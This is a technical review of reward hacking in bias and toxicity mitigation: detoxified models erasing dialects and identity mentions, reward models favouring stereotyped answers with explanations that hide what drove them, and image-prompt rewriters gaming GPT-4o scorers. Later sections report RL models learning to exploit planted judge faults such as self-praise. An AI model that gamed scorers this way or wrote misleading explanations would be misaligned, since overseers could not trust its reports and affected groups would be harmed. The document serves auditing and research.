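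They generated 25 continuations of each prompt and measured the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring above 0.5. On toxic prompts, the strongest combinations reduced this share from 87% to 8%. Human ratings of toxicity also fell, and methods with lower average scores generally had lower human ratings, so the improvement was real on average.

Among continuations that the classifier scored above 0.75 for toxicity, people judged a much smaller share to be toxic after detoxification than before. With the strongest methods, most of these continuations were false positives, and many mentioned identity groups. For the generator trained on the most strictly filtered data, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

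Detoxification can increase the share of flagged texts that are harmless, even if the classifier gets no worse. Suppose the classifier flags 80% of toxic texts and 2% of harmless ones. If 100 of 1,000 texts are toxic, it flags 80 toxic texts and 18 harmless ones, so 18% of the flagged texts are harmless. If detoxification leaves only 10 toxic texts among the 1,000, it flags 8 toxic texts and about 20 harmless ones, so 71% of the flagged texts are harmless.

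Welbl and colleagues mainly found harmless text with high toxicity scores, whereas reward hacking a toxicity classifier would produce toxic text with low scores. The danger in their case comes from continuing to lower the scores once most of the remaining high ones are false alarms, because the easiest way for the generator to reduce its average further is to stop writing about gay people.

Welbl and colleagues measured *loss*, which shows how badly a generator predicts existing text. Before filtering, loss was almost the same for Wikipedia sentences about female actors (3.414) and male actors (3.412). Filtering the training data raised loss more for the sentences about women. Among the ethnic groups tested, loss rose most for sentences about Hispanic Americans, which the original generator had predicted best.

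Even an unchanged loss would not rule out this harm. Welbl and colleagues proved that if a filter on the outputs accepts at least a fraction ε of them, the loss per token of a text with n tokens can rise by at most

−(log ε) / n.

For a text of 100 tokens and a filter that accepts at least a quarter of the outputs, the limit is about 0.014. A filter that rejected every text about a female actor could stay within this limit and still remove women from everything users see.

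Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found a similar drawback for African American English. They applied four detoxification methods to a medium-sized GPT-2 and tested it on pairs of equivalent, harmless tweets, one in African American English and the other in what they call White-aligned English. Pairing the tweets kept the content roughly constant while the dialect changed.

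Their measure was *perplexity*, which rises as prediction gets worse. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on the African American English tweets. As they increased the strength of GeDi, a method that uses a second language model to steer the first away from toxic words, the ratio grew to almost 400. At that point, the steered model had practically lost the ability to continue text in the dialect.

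Crowdworkers also saw the effect when they compared continuations from the detoxified models with those from the original model, using 50 prompts in each dialect. All the methods reduced toxicity, but text quality was consistently lower for the African American English prompts, where the detoxified models were especially likely to drift off topic. Training on online comments and testing on tweets probably caused part of the general loss of quality, but that alone would not explain the difference between the dialects.

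Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the toxicity labels. Annotators unfamiliar with African American English often mistake it for toxic language, so classifiers learn to penalise the dialect as well as the names of groups. The researchers expected prompts and triggers to have the same effect but did not test them. A rewriter could easily produce this effect by translating a user's message into standard English before the generator receives it. The score would improve, and the user would get a reply in a dialect they had not used.

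A classifier with this fault can also show a gap between dialects where human raters find none. When Welbl and colleagues gave their most strictly filtered generator tweets to continue, the classifier flagged toxic continuations for 22% of the African American English tweets and 14% of the others. Human raters gave the continuations average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04 respectively, which is not a meaningful difference. An operator who used the classifier to equalise the dialects would be correcting a gap that did not appear in the human ratings.

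### Stereotyped answers with incomplete explanations

Current language models often explain their answers, which gives a scorer more text to judge and a model more ways to look fair. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) studied how general reward models choose among such answers. Their first experiment selected outputs without changing the prompts or the model's weights.

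Each question had a blank for a pronoun, as in a sentence about a client who calls a toolmaker after hearing a good review of ___ service. The researchers instructed Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, to choose the male or female pronoun, explain its choice, and not rely on stereotypes about occupations. They generated 16 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward.

Selection by reward raised the share of answers that followed the occupational stereotype from 56.7% to 72.4%. To test whether the occupation was responsible, the researchers replaced it with a neutral word such as "person". The share fell by 7.6 points without selection and by 20.9 points with selection. The larger drop brought it to about 51%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The reward model was therefore favouring answers that depended on the occupation, despite the instruction.

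The share of explanations that acknowledged using the occupation rose by 7 points, from 23.3% to 30.3%, while the share of stereotyped answers rose by almost 16 points. Selection therefore widened the gap between the actual influences on the answers and those acknowledged in the explanations. It did not suppress acknowledgement altogether, although the researchers' term for the problem, "CoT hacking" (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer), might suggest that it did. Another language model decided whether an explanation counted as an acknowledgement, so the exact percentages depend partly on that judge.

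Ferreira and colleagues also trained Llama on the reward model's choices, and the trained versions gave more stereotyped answers than the original. In similar training on mathematics problems, the prompt contained a solution that the model was not supposed to use. This training raised accuracy and often made the model's explanations less informative about where its answers came from.

This happens because the reward model receives only the prompt and the response. It can penalise an explanation that mentions the toolmaker's likely sex, but it can't detect whether an explanation that omits this is honest. A bias scorer that scores explanations would have the same limitation. If a rewriter added "explain why your answer is free of stereotypes" to the prompt, the explanations could get a better score while the model kept choosing the same pronouns.

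Ferreira and colleagues propose giving the reward model information about whether the answer changes when the occupation is removed. In their controlled tests, this reduced the number of misleading explanations. The method requires at least one more generator run per question, and someone has to know in advance which word might trigger the stereotype.

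## When image generators are steered by learned scores

Few studies optimise image prompts directly against a stereotype score. The two closest both use GPT-4o as the scorer. One rewrites each prompt once, and the other repeats the process up to five times.

### A judge that also writes the prompts

*Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (Barve, Mao and colleagues, 2025) introduced a scorer called the Social Stereotype Index. GPT-4o answers a list of yes-or-no questions about the images, such as whether they reinforce a negative stereotype about gender, clothing or background. The index is the share of questions answered "yes", from 0 to 1, so a higher value means more stereotyping.

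The researchers wrote 100 queries about nationalities, occupations and adjectives, such as "a photo of a Bangladeshi person". Three commercial generators produced four images for each query, 1,200 in all. GPT-4o then rewrote every query, and the same generators produced a new set. The index fell from 0.36 to 0.14 for nationalities (61%), from 0.35 to 0.11 for occupations (69%) and from 0.37 to 0.18 for adjectives (51%).

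In this refinement, GPT-4o listed the stereotypes in the first images, wrote the new prompt from instructions that included this list, and then scored the new images. It had also helped the researchers write the questions. Each query got only one rewrite, so there was no repeated search that could find GPT-4o's scoring errors. But GPT-4o could still score its own mistakes favourably, as it could in *KG-FairDiff*.

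To check the scorer, two of the researchers reviewed its answers for 90 sets of images, half of them refined, and agreed with about 88%. Even with agreement this good, the measured improvement could be wrong. GPT-4o's error rate was about 14% on the initial images and 11% on the refined ones. If all the errors on the initial images were false alarms and all those on the refined images were missed stereotypes, the true index would have risen from about 0.22 to 0.25 instead of improving. Errors this one-sided are unlikely, but the published accuracy figures do not show how many errors were false alarms and how many were missed stereotypes.

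In the manual inspection, the refined prompt for "a musician" still produced a Black man with a guitar, now at a public concert instead of in an isolated studio. "A dietitian" still produced only women, in more public settings. Five of the nine questions for occupations concern expression, clothing, background, props and gestures, so a rewriter can lower the index a good deal without changing who is in the picture. GPT-4o did report about 54% fewer gender stereotypes in the refined occupation images, but the whole index fell by more, 69%.

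Refinement also made some images less specific. The rewritten query for a Bangladeshi person asked for someone confident and smartly dressed in a city, and the results included corporate offices. Refined images often showed several people instead of one. For "a photo of a felon", the index fell from 0.77 to 0.33, but the researchers thought the new images matched the request less closely.

This loss of fit is mainly the researchers' own observation. In interviews, 17 people each compared nine pairs of image sets. They preferred the refined set about as often as the initial one (72 times to 66) and had no clear preference in the other 15 comparisons. Some participants found stereotyped images closer to what they had expected. The interviews can't confirm or refute the fall in the index, because participants chose the set they liked better, whereas the raters in DJ-PO's human test ranked images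 by stereotype.

### A loop whose score rose while some generators got worse

*KG-FairDiff* comes closest to a direct test of input optimisation against a learned score of social bias. In one set of trials, GPT-4o's scores for the prompts rose from 30–35 to 90–92. (The caption of these results describes lower scores as better, which contradicts the loop's rule of accepting only high scores and is probably a mistake.)

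The researchers measured the images separately, using 100 occupation prompts and ten images per prompt. One of their measures is the *effective number* of groups, which is the number of equally common groups that would be as diverse as the actual mix. For race, it can range from 1 to 7 because the classifier has seven race categories.

| Generator | Effective number of race groups before | After refinement |
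|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 3.97 | 3.52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.73 | 3.19 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.55 | 3.28 |
| SD Lightning | 3.38 | 3.92 |
| Zimage | 2.82 | 2.88 |
| SD 3.5 Large | 2.21 | 2.63 |
| Qwen-VL-2512 | 1.56 | 2.82 |

Racial diversity fell in the three generators that started with the most and rose in the other four. The study lists an eighth generator, GPT-5-image, but its results match those of GPT-Image-1 in every cell, so one set may be a copying error.

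Gender balance could also get worse. The published figures for SD 3.5 Large imply that the gender split went from about 46–54 to about 32–68, but they don't show which gender gained.

*KG-FairDiff* attributes such setbacks to the generators' built-in safety and diversity filters, and to conflicting cultural cues. A simpler explanation might also account for the pattern in the table. One of the paper's example rewrites adds "male" and "middle-aged" to a prompt that specified neither. Such details can introduce a different kind of person if the generator always draws the same kind, but they make all ten images alike if its output already varies.

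Whatever the cause, no one could have detected the problem from a score based only on the prompt. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure how well the score tracks diversity in the images, and that using the same model to write and judge is circular. They also did not compare the results with rewrites made without the retrieved stereotypes, so the source of the gains is uncertain.

These results are consistent with reward hacking, since the score improved while diversity fell in some generators. They don't prove it, because nobody has shown that the loop selected particular wordings because of scoring errors. The search was also mild, with at most five rounds and a fixed threshold.

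In a comparison that used Stable Diffusion, the image classifier found 395 fewer faces after refinement. The researchers suggest that the classifier misses more non-Western faces, in which case the gains in diversity could be larger than measured. If the refined images instead contained fewer people, some may have lost part of what the user asked for. The face count can't show which explanation is correct.

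Stronger searches are feasible. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) describes one that runs in the opposite direction, towards prompts that produce skewed images. It combines two scores:

- A language model's probability for the prompt, which penalises unnatural text.
- A classifier's estimate that the image will show a chosen attribute, such as a particular gender. The classifier reads the generator's internal activations.

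The language model's instructions rule out obvious references to the attribute, so the search targets ordinary wording with a hidden effect. A debiasing system could use the same method with the opposite goal, but it would be searching for the classifier's errors as well as fairer prompts.

*BiasIG* (2026), a benchmark for social bias in image generators, proposes using its own measurements as feedback to refine prompts repeatedly. The refinement would then take the generated images into account, which *KG-FairDiff* does not do. But a good result on the benchmark after such a search would no longer be independent evidence of success.

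### When the generator ignores the request

A rewriter can write a prompt that any reasonable scorer would approve and still get a stereotyped picture. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens across 1,831 scenes, each with a neutral prompt, a prompt that requests the stereotype and a prompt that requests its opposite. The image generator Qwen-Image drew a man for the neutral prompt "a mover helping with relocation", and it still drew a man in every image sampled when the prompt asked for "a woman mover".

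Across the benchmark, 52% of the images Qwen-Image generated from neutral prompts showed the stereotype and 5% showed the opposite. These rates don't apply to prompts in general, because the researchers kept only the 1,831 of 4,705 scenes that tended to produce stereotypes. Explicit requests give a more useful comparison, with those for the stereotype succeeding in 72.0% of images and those for the opposite in 48.1%.

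The gap was largest in scenes where all three neutral images showed the stereotype. In those scenes, Qwen-Image followed 97% of requests for the stereotype and 54% of requests for its opposite. It drew the stereotype anyway in 31% of the images for the opposite request. Stable Diffusion 3, which the researchers had not used to select the scenes, showed the same pattern. A scorer that takes only the prompt as input would give "a woman mover" full credit whatever the image showed, so it would err most often in the scenes that most need correction.

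*Mem2Fair* (2026), a system for video prompts, accounts for such failures. It adds to the prompt whichever attribute is furthest below its target share, such as "female" for a doctor, and a classifier then checks the video. The system updates its running count with the person the classifier detected instead of the one the prompt requested.

Dai and colleagues also tested whether rewriting could weaken the defaults. They had the vision-language model Qwen3-VL rewrite each neutral prompt once, with or without a description of the relevant stereotype. Qwen3-VL then gave each image i a stereotypicality score b_i from 0 to 5, where higher means more stereotyped, and judged whether it still matched the original prompt (Y_i = 1) or not (Y_i = 0). The combined score is

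S = 100 × the average of Y_i(1 − b_i/5).

An image that has lost the requested scene therefore earns nothing, however free of stereotype it is.

| Information given to the rewriter | Average stereotypicality | Images matching the prompt | Combined score S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, no rewriting | 3.39 | 87.5% | 27.4 |
| None | 3.01 | 76.4% | 26.6 |
| A stereotype retrieved from a database | 2.85 | 77.1% | 30.3 |
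| The prompt's own stereotype | 2.60 | 80.4% | 36.0 |

Without information about the stereotype, the rewriter reduced stereotypes but lost enough of the requested content to cancel the gain. Retrieval found the right stereotype for only 40% of prompts. When the researchers removed that stereotype from the database, S fell to 26.2, below its value without rewriting.

They also tried shifting the prompt's embedding away from a stereotyped description and towards its opposite. The version with the lowest average stereotypicality, 1.01, matched the original prompt in only 23% of images. An optimiser given only the stereotypicality score would have chosen this version.

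Because Qwen3-VL had both written the rewrites and graded the images, the researchers had another model, InternVL3, score the images for 297 of the scenes. On these scenes, rewriting with the prompt's own stereotype raised S by 6.1 points when Qwen3-VL graded the images. When InternVL3 graded them, S fell by 1.9 points, a drop that could be due to chance.

The reduction in stereotypes has some independent support, although the result looks like a judge favouring its own work. Both models found fewer stereotypes after rewriting, with average scores 19% lower under Qwen3-VL and 14% lower under InternVL3. Whether the reduction was worth the poorer match to the prompt depends on the judge. InternVL3 gave low scores even to the original images, so an equal percentage improvement amounted to fewer points and no longer made up for the images that stopped matching the prompt. InternVL3's scores also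 correlated less well with human ratings, at 0.46 against 0.76 for Qwen3-VL.

### When added diversity goes too far

A generator can also take a request for diversity too far. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* added diversity instructions to prompts for five occupations and gave them to five generators. People labelled the roughly 500 images. No learned scorer guided the prompts, so the results show what the instructions do before any optimisation.

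DALL-E 3's images of CEOs became more racially varied, going from 80% Asian, 10% Black and 10% White to 40% Asian, 20% Black and 40% White, but the share of women rose from 70% to 100%. Grok-2 Image's pictures of CEOs and software engineers went from showing no women to showing only women. Stable Diffusion XL Turbo replaced ten White nurses with Black ones and ten White teachers with Asian ones, but all of them were still women. FLUX.1-dev's nurses barely changed, remaining all female and mostly White.

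Each combination had only ten images, and the racial percentages leave out people whom the annotators placed in other groups, so small differences mean little. But a change from ten men to ten women is hard to attribute to chance. A scorer that rated each image separately could still give each of Grok-2's ten images of female CEOs the maximum score.

In February 2024, Google's Gemini drew people of colour as Nazi-era German soldiers when asked for historical scenes, and Google suspended its images of people. Google explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The added diversity defeated the request, but Google's explanation did not mention a learned bias scorer, so this is not a known case of reward hacking.

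Overcorrection isn't inevitable. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) presents FairPro, which has the language model inside an image generator check each prompt for demographic assumptions and adapt its standing instructions. In tests on two generators, FairPro reduced measured social bias without reducing image quality or fit to the prompt. It does not search for the highest score, so these results don't show what would happen under stronger optimisation.

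### Quality scorers that pull the other way

Some debiasing loops also use a quality scorer, which does not measure bias. PickScore, ImageReward and HPS estimate which images people prefer, and CLIP estimates how well an image matches a caption. Noise experiments by Abdel Magid and colleagues show that such scorers can affect how people in the images are depicted.

The researchers adjusted the generator's starting noise ε with the rule

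ε_(t+1) = ε_t + η ∇[K(ε_t) + λR(G(ε_t, p), p)].

G(ε_t, p) is the image generated from noise ε_t and prompt p, and R is its quality score. K keeps the noise within its normal range, λ sets the weight of the score, η is the step size, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the noise. Each of the 100 steps moves the noise in the direction that most improves the weighted total.

In the race test, the researchers first searched for noise that produced a person of a chosen race and gender from a neutral prompt such as "photo of a doctor". They then optimised that noise for quality. On average, 76.1% of the non-White images became White-presenting with ImageReward, 89.2% with HPS and 36.2% with CLIP. Images that started with a White person nearly always still showed a White person afterwards.

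A CLIP model assigned these labels by comparing each image with photographs of people who had stated their own race and gender. HPS is also a version of CLIP, so the measurement was not fully independent of the scorer. The researchers also ran the experiment in reverse, minimising the quality score, and the results make labelling error alone a less likely explanation. Non-White people were more likely to keep their original label, and with HPS and ImageReward some people of other groups became Black-presenting.

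The prompts in the sexualisation test named a gender, and some also named a race or an activity, as in "full body photo of a female eating a pizza". A separate classifier flagged images with any degree of sexual or otherwise unsafe content. Optimising for PickScore raised the share of flagged images by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The proportion of visible skin also rose more than twice as much for women as for men.

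The scores of existing images help explain the shift in race. When the researchers compared pictures that differed mainly in the person's race or gender, HPS and ImageReward ranked pictures of White people highest, even when the caption was an insult such as "dishonest". When the caption named an occupation, the scorers tended to favour the gender that mostly does that job. A quality scorer with this tendency scores the stereotyped picture higher, while a bias scorer scores the other one higher.

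Abdel Magid and colleagues did not optimise prompts, and a rewriter has less control over an image than a search over its noise does. Still, a rewriter that receives both scores faces this conflict. Suppose it maximises

C = B + wQ,

where B is the bias score (higher means less stereotyped), Q is the quality score and w is the weight on quality. Replacing a male CEO with a woman might raise B by 0.3 and lower Q by 0.2. Moving the same man from an office to a street café might raise B by 0.2 and leave Q unchanged. With w = 1, the woman adds 0.1 to the total and the café adds 0.2, so the rewriter keeps the man.

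These figures are invented, but the Social Stereotype Index could lead to such a choice because it rewards a new background as well as a different person. Raising w to get better-looking pictures would make a picture of the woman even less likely, and with w above 1.5, replacing the man would lower the total score.

Some debiasing methods use one of these general scorers as their only guide. In *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*, Kim, Kim and Baik (2026) use feedback from CLIP to adjust the prompt's embedding during image generation. They report less demographic bias and competitive image quality. Because they use CLIP to steer towards chosen attributes, its general preferences may matter less than they did in the noise experiments. But CLIP tended to rank pictures of Black people last in the comparisons of existing images, and an evaluation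 that also relied on CLIP could miss the same bias.

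## Testing whether a better score means less bias

An operator whose loop has improved a bias score needs evidence from outside the scorer that social bias has fallen. An audit can collect that evidence in six steps:

1. Score contrast pairs, such as "a CEO", "a male CEO" and "a female CEO".
2. Score control rewrites, which the rewriter produces without the scorer.
3. Have people and a second scorer rate the outputs at several points in the search.
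4. Measure whole sets of outputs.
5. Count what the rewriter inserts into the prompts.
6. Check that the outputs still show what the user asked for.

If the scorer reads only prompts, steps 1, 2 and 5 need no new images, so an operator can easily repeat them after every change to the system.

### Contrast pairs and control rewrites

The operator should write down the right order of the contrast pairs before seeing any scores. If a higher score means less stereotyped, "a female CEO" should score above "a CEO", and "a male CEO" should score no higher than "a CEO". For nurses, the two genders change places. One number then shows whether the scorer has learned which people are stereotypical for which job:

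D = [s(female CEO) − s(male CEO)] − [s(female nurse) − s(male nurse)].

D should be clearly positive. It is close to 0 if the scorer prefers women in every job, or if it gives equal credit for any mention of gender. The second case is one explanation of DJ-PO's "male CEO" error.

Paraphrases such as "a chief executive" and "the head of a company" show how much the score varies when only the wording changes. If the scores for ten paraphrases have a standard deviation of 0.04, a difference of 0.03 between "a CEO" and "a male CEO" means little. But Gupta and Brown found that generators sometimes draw different people for different phrasings, so the operator should look at some of the pictures before treating this variation as error.

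The pairs should also resemble the prompts that users write. Wang and colleagues, who found the preference for triple spaces, also found that the same reward model favoured lists in how-to guides but not in a broad mix of answers. They had models from three companies write the pairs and pooled the results, because a model that edits one feature of a text may systematically change others.

Contrast pairs can't reveal a fault that nobody suspected, and they don't show what the generator will draw.

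Control rewrites show how much of the gain comes from the scorer. They should be made in the same way as the optimised prompts, with the same language model, instructions and number of attempts, except that the operator picks one of the attempts at random instead of by score. They should also match the optimised prompts in length, since some scorers reward longer texts. The gap between the original prompts and the controls measures the effect of rewriting, and the gap between the controls and the optimised prompts measures the effect of selection. A further set of rewrites could add only neutral details, such as furniture or lighting. If these also raise the score, the scorer is rewarding detail.

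A control can greatly change how a result is interpreted. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a general reward model on examples designed to correct its faults, and its score on a reward-hacking benchmark rose from 70.2 to 77.8. Fine-tuning on an equal amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 74.8, so about 60% of the improvement did not depend on the special examples. For two other reward models, the share was about 71% and 60%.

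Scores alone can't show whether the controls or the optimised prompts produce less biased pictures, so the next step should include pictures from both.

### Ratings from people and a second scorer

In the third step, the operator runs the search past its usual stopping point and saves the best-scoring version of each prompt so far after, say, 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 candidates. The generator makes new pictures from these versions, the original prompts and the controls. People rate how stereotyped the pictures are, in random order and without seeing the prompt, the score or the number of candidates. A second scorer, not used in the search, rates the same pictures. It should have different training labels from the first scorer and preferably a different base model.

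The operator then plots all the ratings against the number of candidates. The table lists some likely patterns.

| Score used in the search | Second scorer | Human ratings | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improves | Improves | Improve | A real reduction in bias, at least within single pictures |
| Improves | No change | No change | Reward hacking, or too few ratings to detect a gain |
| Improves | Improves | No change | An error that both scorers share, or too few ratings |
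| Improves | Improves, then worsens | Improve, then worsen | Overoptimisation; the peak shows where to stop |

Raters can miss a stereotype that they take for granted, especially if they come from the same small group as the scorer's original annotators. Raters who look at one picture at a time also can't tell when many pictures are nearly the same.

### Sets of outputs and inserted words

Set-level measures can detect that repetition. The operator should apply them to new pictures, because the winning prompt may have won because of a lucky batch. The operator needs about 60 pictures from each version of the prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of women among CEOs from 10% to 30%. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% requires about 200 from each.

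Each occupation needs its own figure, because a fall in the share of women among CEOs and a rise among nurses would cancel out in an average. A set-level measure also misses anything the operator doesn't count, such as whether the women in the pictures are running the meeting or taking notes.

For the fifth step, the operator compares each prompt with its rewrite, lists the added descriptions and counts them by attribute and occupation. A useful summary is the effective number of values, similar to *KG-FairDiff*'s measure of racial diversity. One formula for it is

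1 / Σ p_i²,

where p_i is the share of insertions that have value i. The result is 1 if every insertion is the same. These counts reveal substitution that both the scorer and individual raters may approve of, as with DJ-PO's repeated Buddhists. But they cover only the prompts, which the generator may not follow, so the operator still needs the set-level measures.

### Did the user get what they asked for?

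In the last step, people see the user's original prompt beside a picture made from either that prompt or its rewrite, without knowing which. They answer questions about the picture, such as whether it shows a person, whether that person is working as a CEO and whether the setting is an office. Their answers identify rewrites that avoid a stereotype by removing the person or changing the subject.

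Asking raters a general question such as "How well does this match?" could penalise the change the operator wants, because some raters find a stereotyped picture closer to what they expected, as some of Barve and colleagues' participants did. Specific questions still can't check for details the user had in mind but left out of the prompt. For example, a user who types "a CEO" for an article about a particular company may reject a picture that passes every question.

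### An audit with invented numbers

Suppose an operator audits a system similar to DJ-PO, in which a higher score means less stereotyped. All the numbers in this example are invented:

- The average score rises from 0.05 for the original prompts to 0.30 for the optimised ones.
- Control rewrites of the same length average 0.28.
- People rate 40 pictures from the original prompts and 40 from the optimised ones for diversity, on a scale from 1 to 7. The averages are 3.1 and 3.2, each with a standard deviation of 1.5.
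- The rewriter has inserted a religion into 100 prompts, and 80 of them name the same one.

The controls account for 0.23 of the 0.25 increase, or 92%. Selection by the scorer adds only about 0.02, so there is little sign that the search found an exploit. The operator also has no reason to credit the scorer with any improvement, because the language model would have scored nearly the same without selection.

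The 0.23 could still be an error. The language model may have written prompts that produce pictures of more varied people, or the scorer may reward the kind of description the language model usually adds. Contrast pairs and rewrites with only neutral details would help distinguish these explanations, but only checking the pictures can show which is correct.

The human ratings are still too imprecise to support a claim that the system works or that it doesn't. The difference of 0.1 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the pictures could have become slightly more stereotyped or improved by half a standard deviation.

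The result for religion is much firmer. The most common religion accounts for 80 of the 100 insertions, so the 95% interval for its share is about 71% to 87%. If the other 20 insertions are spread evenly over four religions, the effective number of religions is 1 / (0.8² + 4 × 0.05²), or about 1.5. The rewrites have introduced a new repetition, regardless of the ratings. If the control rewrites also name this religion about 80% of the time, the repetition comes from the language model. If they name it much less often, the scorer's selection favours it, and repairing the rewriter alone won't be enough.

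### How many ratings are enough?

The number of ratings needed depends on the smallest difference that the operator cares about. If d is that difference in standard deviations, each version needs about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

independent ratings. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d.

Using the same user prompts for both versions can reduce this number, because some occupations get high or low ratings whatever the wording. If the two versions' ratings correlate at r, the operator needs 2(1 − r)(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² prompts, each rated once in both versions. The last column assumes r = 0.5.

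| Smallest difference to detect, in standard deviations | Independent ratings per version | Prompts rated in both versions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 32 |
| 0.3 | 175 | 88 |
| 0.2 | 393 | 197 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 785 |

A difference of 0.3 standard deviations is modest, about half a point on the invented scale. With only 40 independent ratings per version, the operator would miss a real difference of that size about 73% of the time.

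Several ratings of the same picture provide less information than the same number of ratings of different pictures. If m people rate each picture and their ratings have a correlation of c, the number of ratings needed is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)c. With five raters per picture and a correlation of 0.4, the number needed rises from 175 to 455, spread over 91 pictures per version.

An operator who wants to claim that two versions are equally good needs a different test, because failing to find a difference doesn't prove that none exists. The usual test checks whether any difference is smaller than a limit chosen in advance. If the limit is 0.3 standard deviations and there is no real difference, an 80% chance of showing this takes about 190 independent ratings per version.

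In this example, measuring the scorer's own contribution would take too many ratings to be practical. Suppose the optimised pictures really are better by 0.3 standard deviations, and selection supplies 8% of that, the same as its share of the score increase. Selection would then contribute 0.024 standard deviations, which would take about 27,000 ratings per version to detect. It would be sensible to conclude that the contribution is too small to matter.

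### Finding faults automatically

Contrast pairs test only the faults that someone has thought of. Two methods from 2026 have language models propose the faults as well. Both examine general reward models for text, and neither has been built for or tested on stereotype scorers.

In Wang and colleagues' method, a language model reads responses with their rewards and suggests features that seem to go with high rewards. Other models edit responses to add or remove each feature A, producing pairs with and without it. R(A) is the average reward with the feature minus the average without it, and J(A) is the share of pairs in which a judge model prefers the version with the feature. The feature counts as a fault if R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 0.5. The search keeps the most promising features, has a language model write variations of them, and repeats the tests.

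How the triple spaces were found shows why the variations help. One sampled response contained a typing error, and the first suggestion was that the reward model favoured spelling mistakes, but these lowered the reward by 0.40 on average. That suggestion led to "repeated or doubled words", which also lowered the reward, and then to "extra spacing between words", which raised it by 0.91.

The search produced 17 candidates from 7 of 20 topics, and 10 of them passed the tests for both the reward model and the judge on new prompts. In a follow-up test on answers about events that had never happened, adding false details raised the reward by 2.5 on average, although the judge preferred the false details in only 16% of pairs.

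To find out what the method misses, the researchers planted known preferences in a reward model. The language model suggested the right feature most often when a moderate share of the responses contained it. The result is rough because each setting had ten trials, but it suggests that the first round could easily miss a phrase that occurs in one response in a hundred. The earlier best-of-n calculation showed that such a phrase can still decide the outcome of a long search.

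*RewardExplainer* trains a language model, called the explainer, to describe what a reward model prefers. The explainer receives two responses and suggests a feature that explains why one has a higher reward. The paper tests each suggestion in both directions. Adding the feature to the lower-scoring response should raise its reward, and removing the feature from the higher-scoring response should lower its reward. The paper then trains the explainer to prefer suggestions that pass both tests.

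On 300 new pairs, 38% to 48% of the explainers' suggestions passed both tests, depending on the models. Without this training, 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's suggestions passed. If an irrelevant edit were equally likely to raise or lower the reward, a quarter of suggestions would pass both tests by chance, so an auditor should confirm a suggestion on many pairs before relying on it. From 50 pairs scored by one reward model, the researchers identified six suspected faults: padding, polished wording, repeating the user's context, broadening the subject, assertive language and precise-looking statements of uncertainty.

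Some edits change more than the feature under test. One question asked why cattle can fly, and the weaker answer wrongly suggested that they have wings. To test whether the reward model preferred direct answers, the editing model added "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start. The reward rose from 0.3 to 3.0, but the added sentence was correct as well as direct, so either quality could explain the rise.

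Such confusion would be harder to avoid with a stereotype scorer. Triple spaces should never affect the reward, so any effect is a fault, but adding "female" to a prompt should change the score by an amount that depends on the job and on what the generator draws. A language model that reads only the prompts can't determine that amount, so ratings of pictures would have to replace the judge in Wang and colleagues' method. Each suggested feature would then require hundreds of ratings.

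### Detecting when exploitation starts

The plot of ratings against search steps can show roughly when a score stops being trustworthy. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested how precisely a detector can find that point in rubric-based training. In this kind of training, a judge model scores another model's responses by written criteria, and reinforcement learning changes that other model's weights so that its responses score higher. The study did not involve stereotypes or prompt rewriting.

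The researchers planted a known fault in the judge:

training score = clean score + 0.5 × b,

where b is 1 if the response has a chosen feature, such as praise for itself, and 0 if it doesn't. Exploitation starts when two quantities both pass a threshold: the average gap between the training score and the clean score, and the share of top-scoring responses that contain the feature. The researchers tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most common starting point.

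The model learned to exploit the planted fault in six of eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. In one run that rewarded self-praise, the model's score on a test of medical answers fell from 42.8 before training to 36.1 after. Training without the fault instead raised the score to 47.4.

Exploitation tended to start earlier when the feature already accompanied good responses. In the two self-praise runs, the feature was initially less common in good responses than in poor ones, and exploitation started only after step 450. In three runs where the feature was about equally common in both, exploitation started by step 116. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern suggests a risk for a scorer such as DJ-PO's. If mentions of personal attributes accompany prompts that really are diverse, a search would probably start exploiting them while the pictures were still improving,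 so the problem would not immediately show up in the human ratings.

The detector is a language-model agent that receives the prompts, responses, criteria and training scores, but not the clean scores. It compares early responses with late ones, guesses what the shortcut is, counts how often it occurs and narrows down when it started. The best version was off by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from one run in which the start was unclear, falling between steps 301 and 443 depending on the thresholds. General coding agents were off by 33 to 70 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which examined fixed samples one step at a time, missed three of the six runs.

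All six runs contained exploitation, so this comparison can't measure the rate of false alarms. Each run had only one planted fault, and real scorers may have several. An operator could still test an audit of a prompt rewriter by planting a fault, such as secretly adding 0.1 to the score of every prompt that contains "sunlit", and then running the search. A sound audit should find a growing gap between the optimised prompts and the controls, no matching gain in the human ratings, and "sunlit" in far too many rewrites.

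### Bias that the outputs don't show

A system can pass tests of its outputs while still treating groups differently in its internal calculations. This is a long-standing concern in research on word embeddings. As *How far can bias go?* (2024) recounts, Gonen and Goldberg argued in 2019 that an apparent reduction in bias may only redistribute it within the embedding space. For instance, a correction could make "nurse" equally distant from "he" and "she" but leave it close to other jobs that people associate with women.

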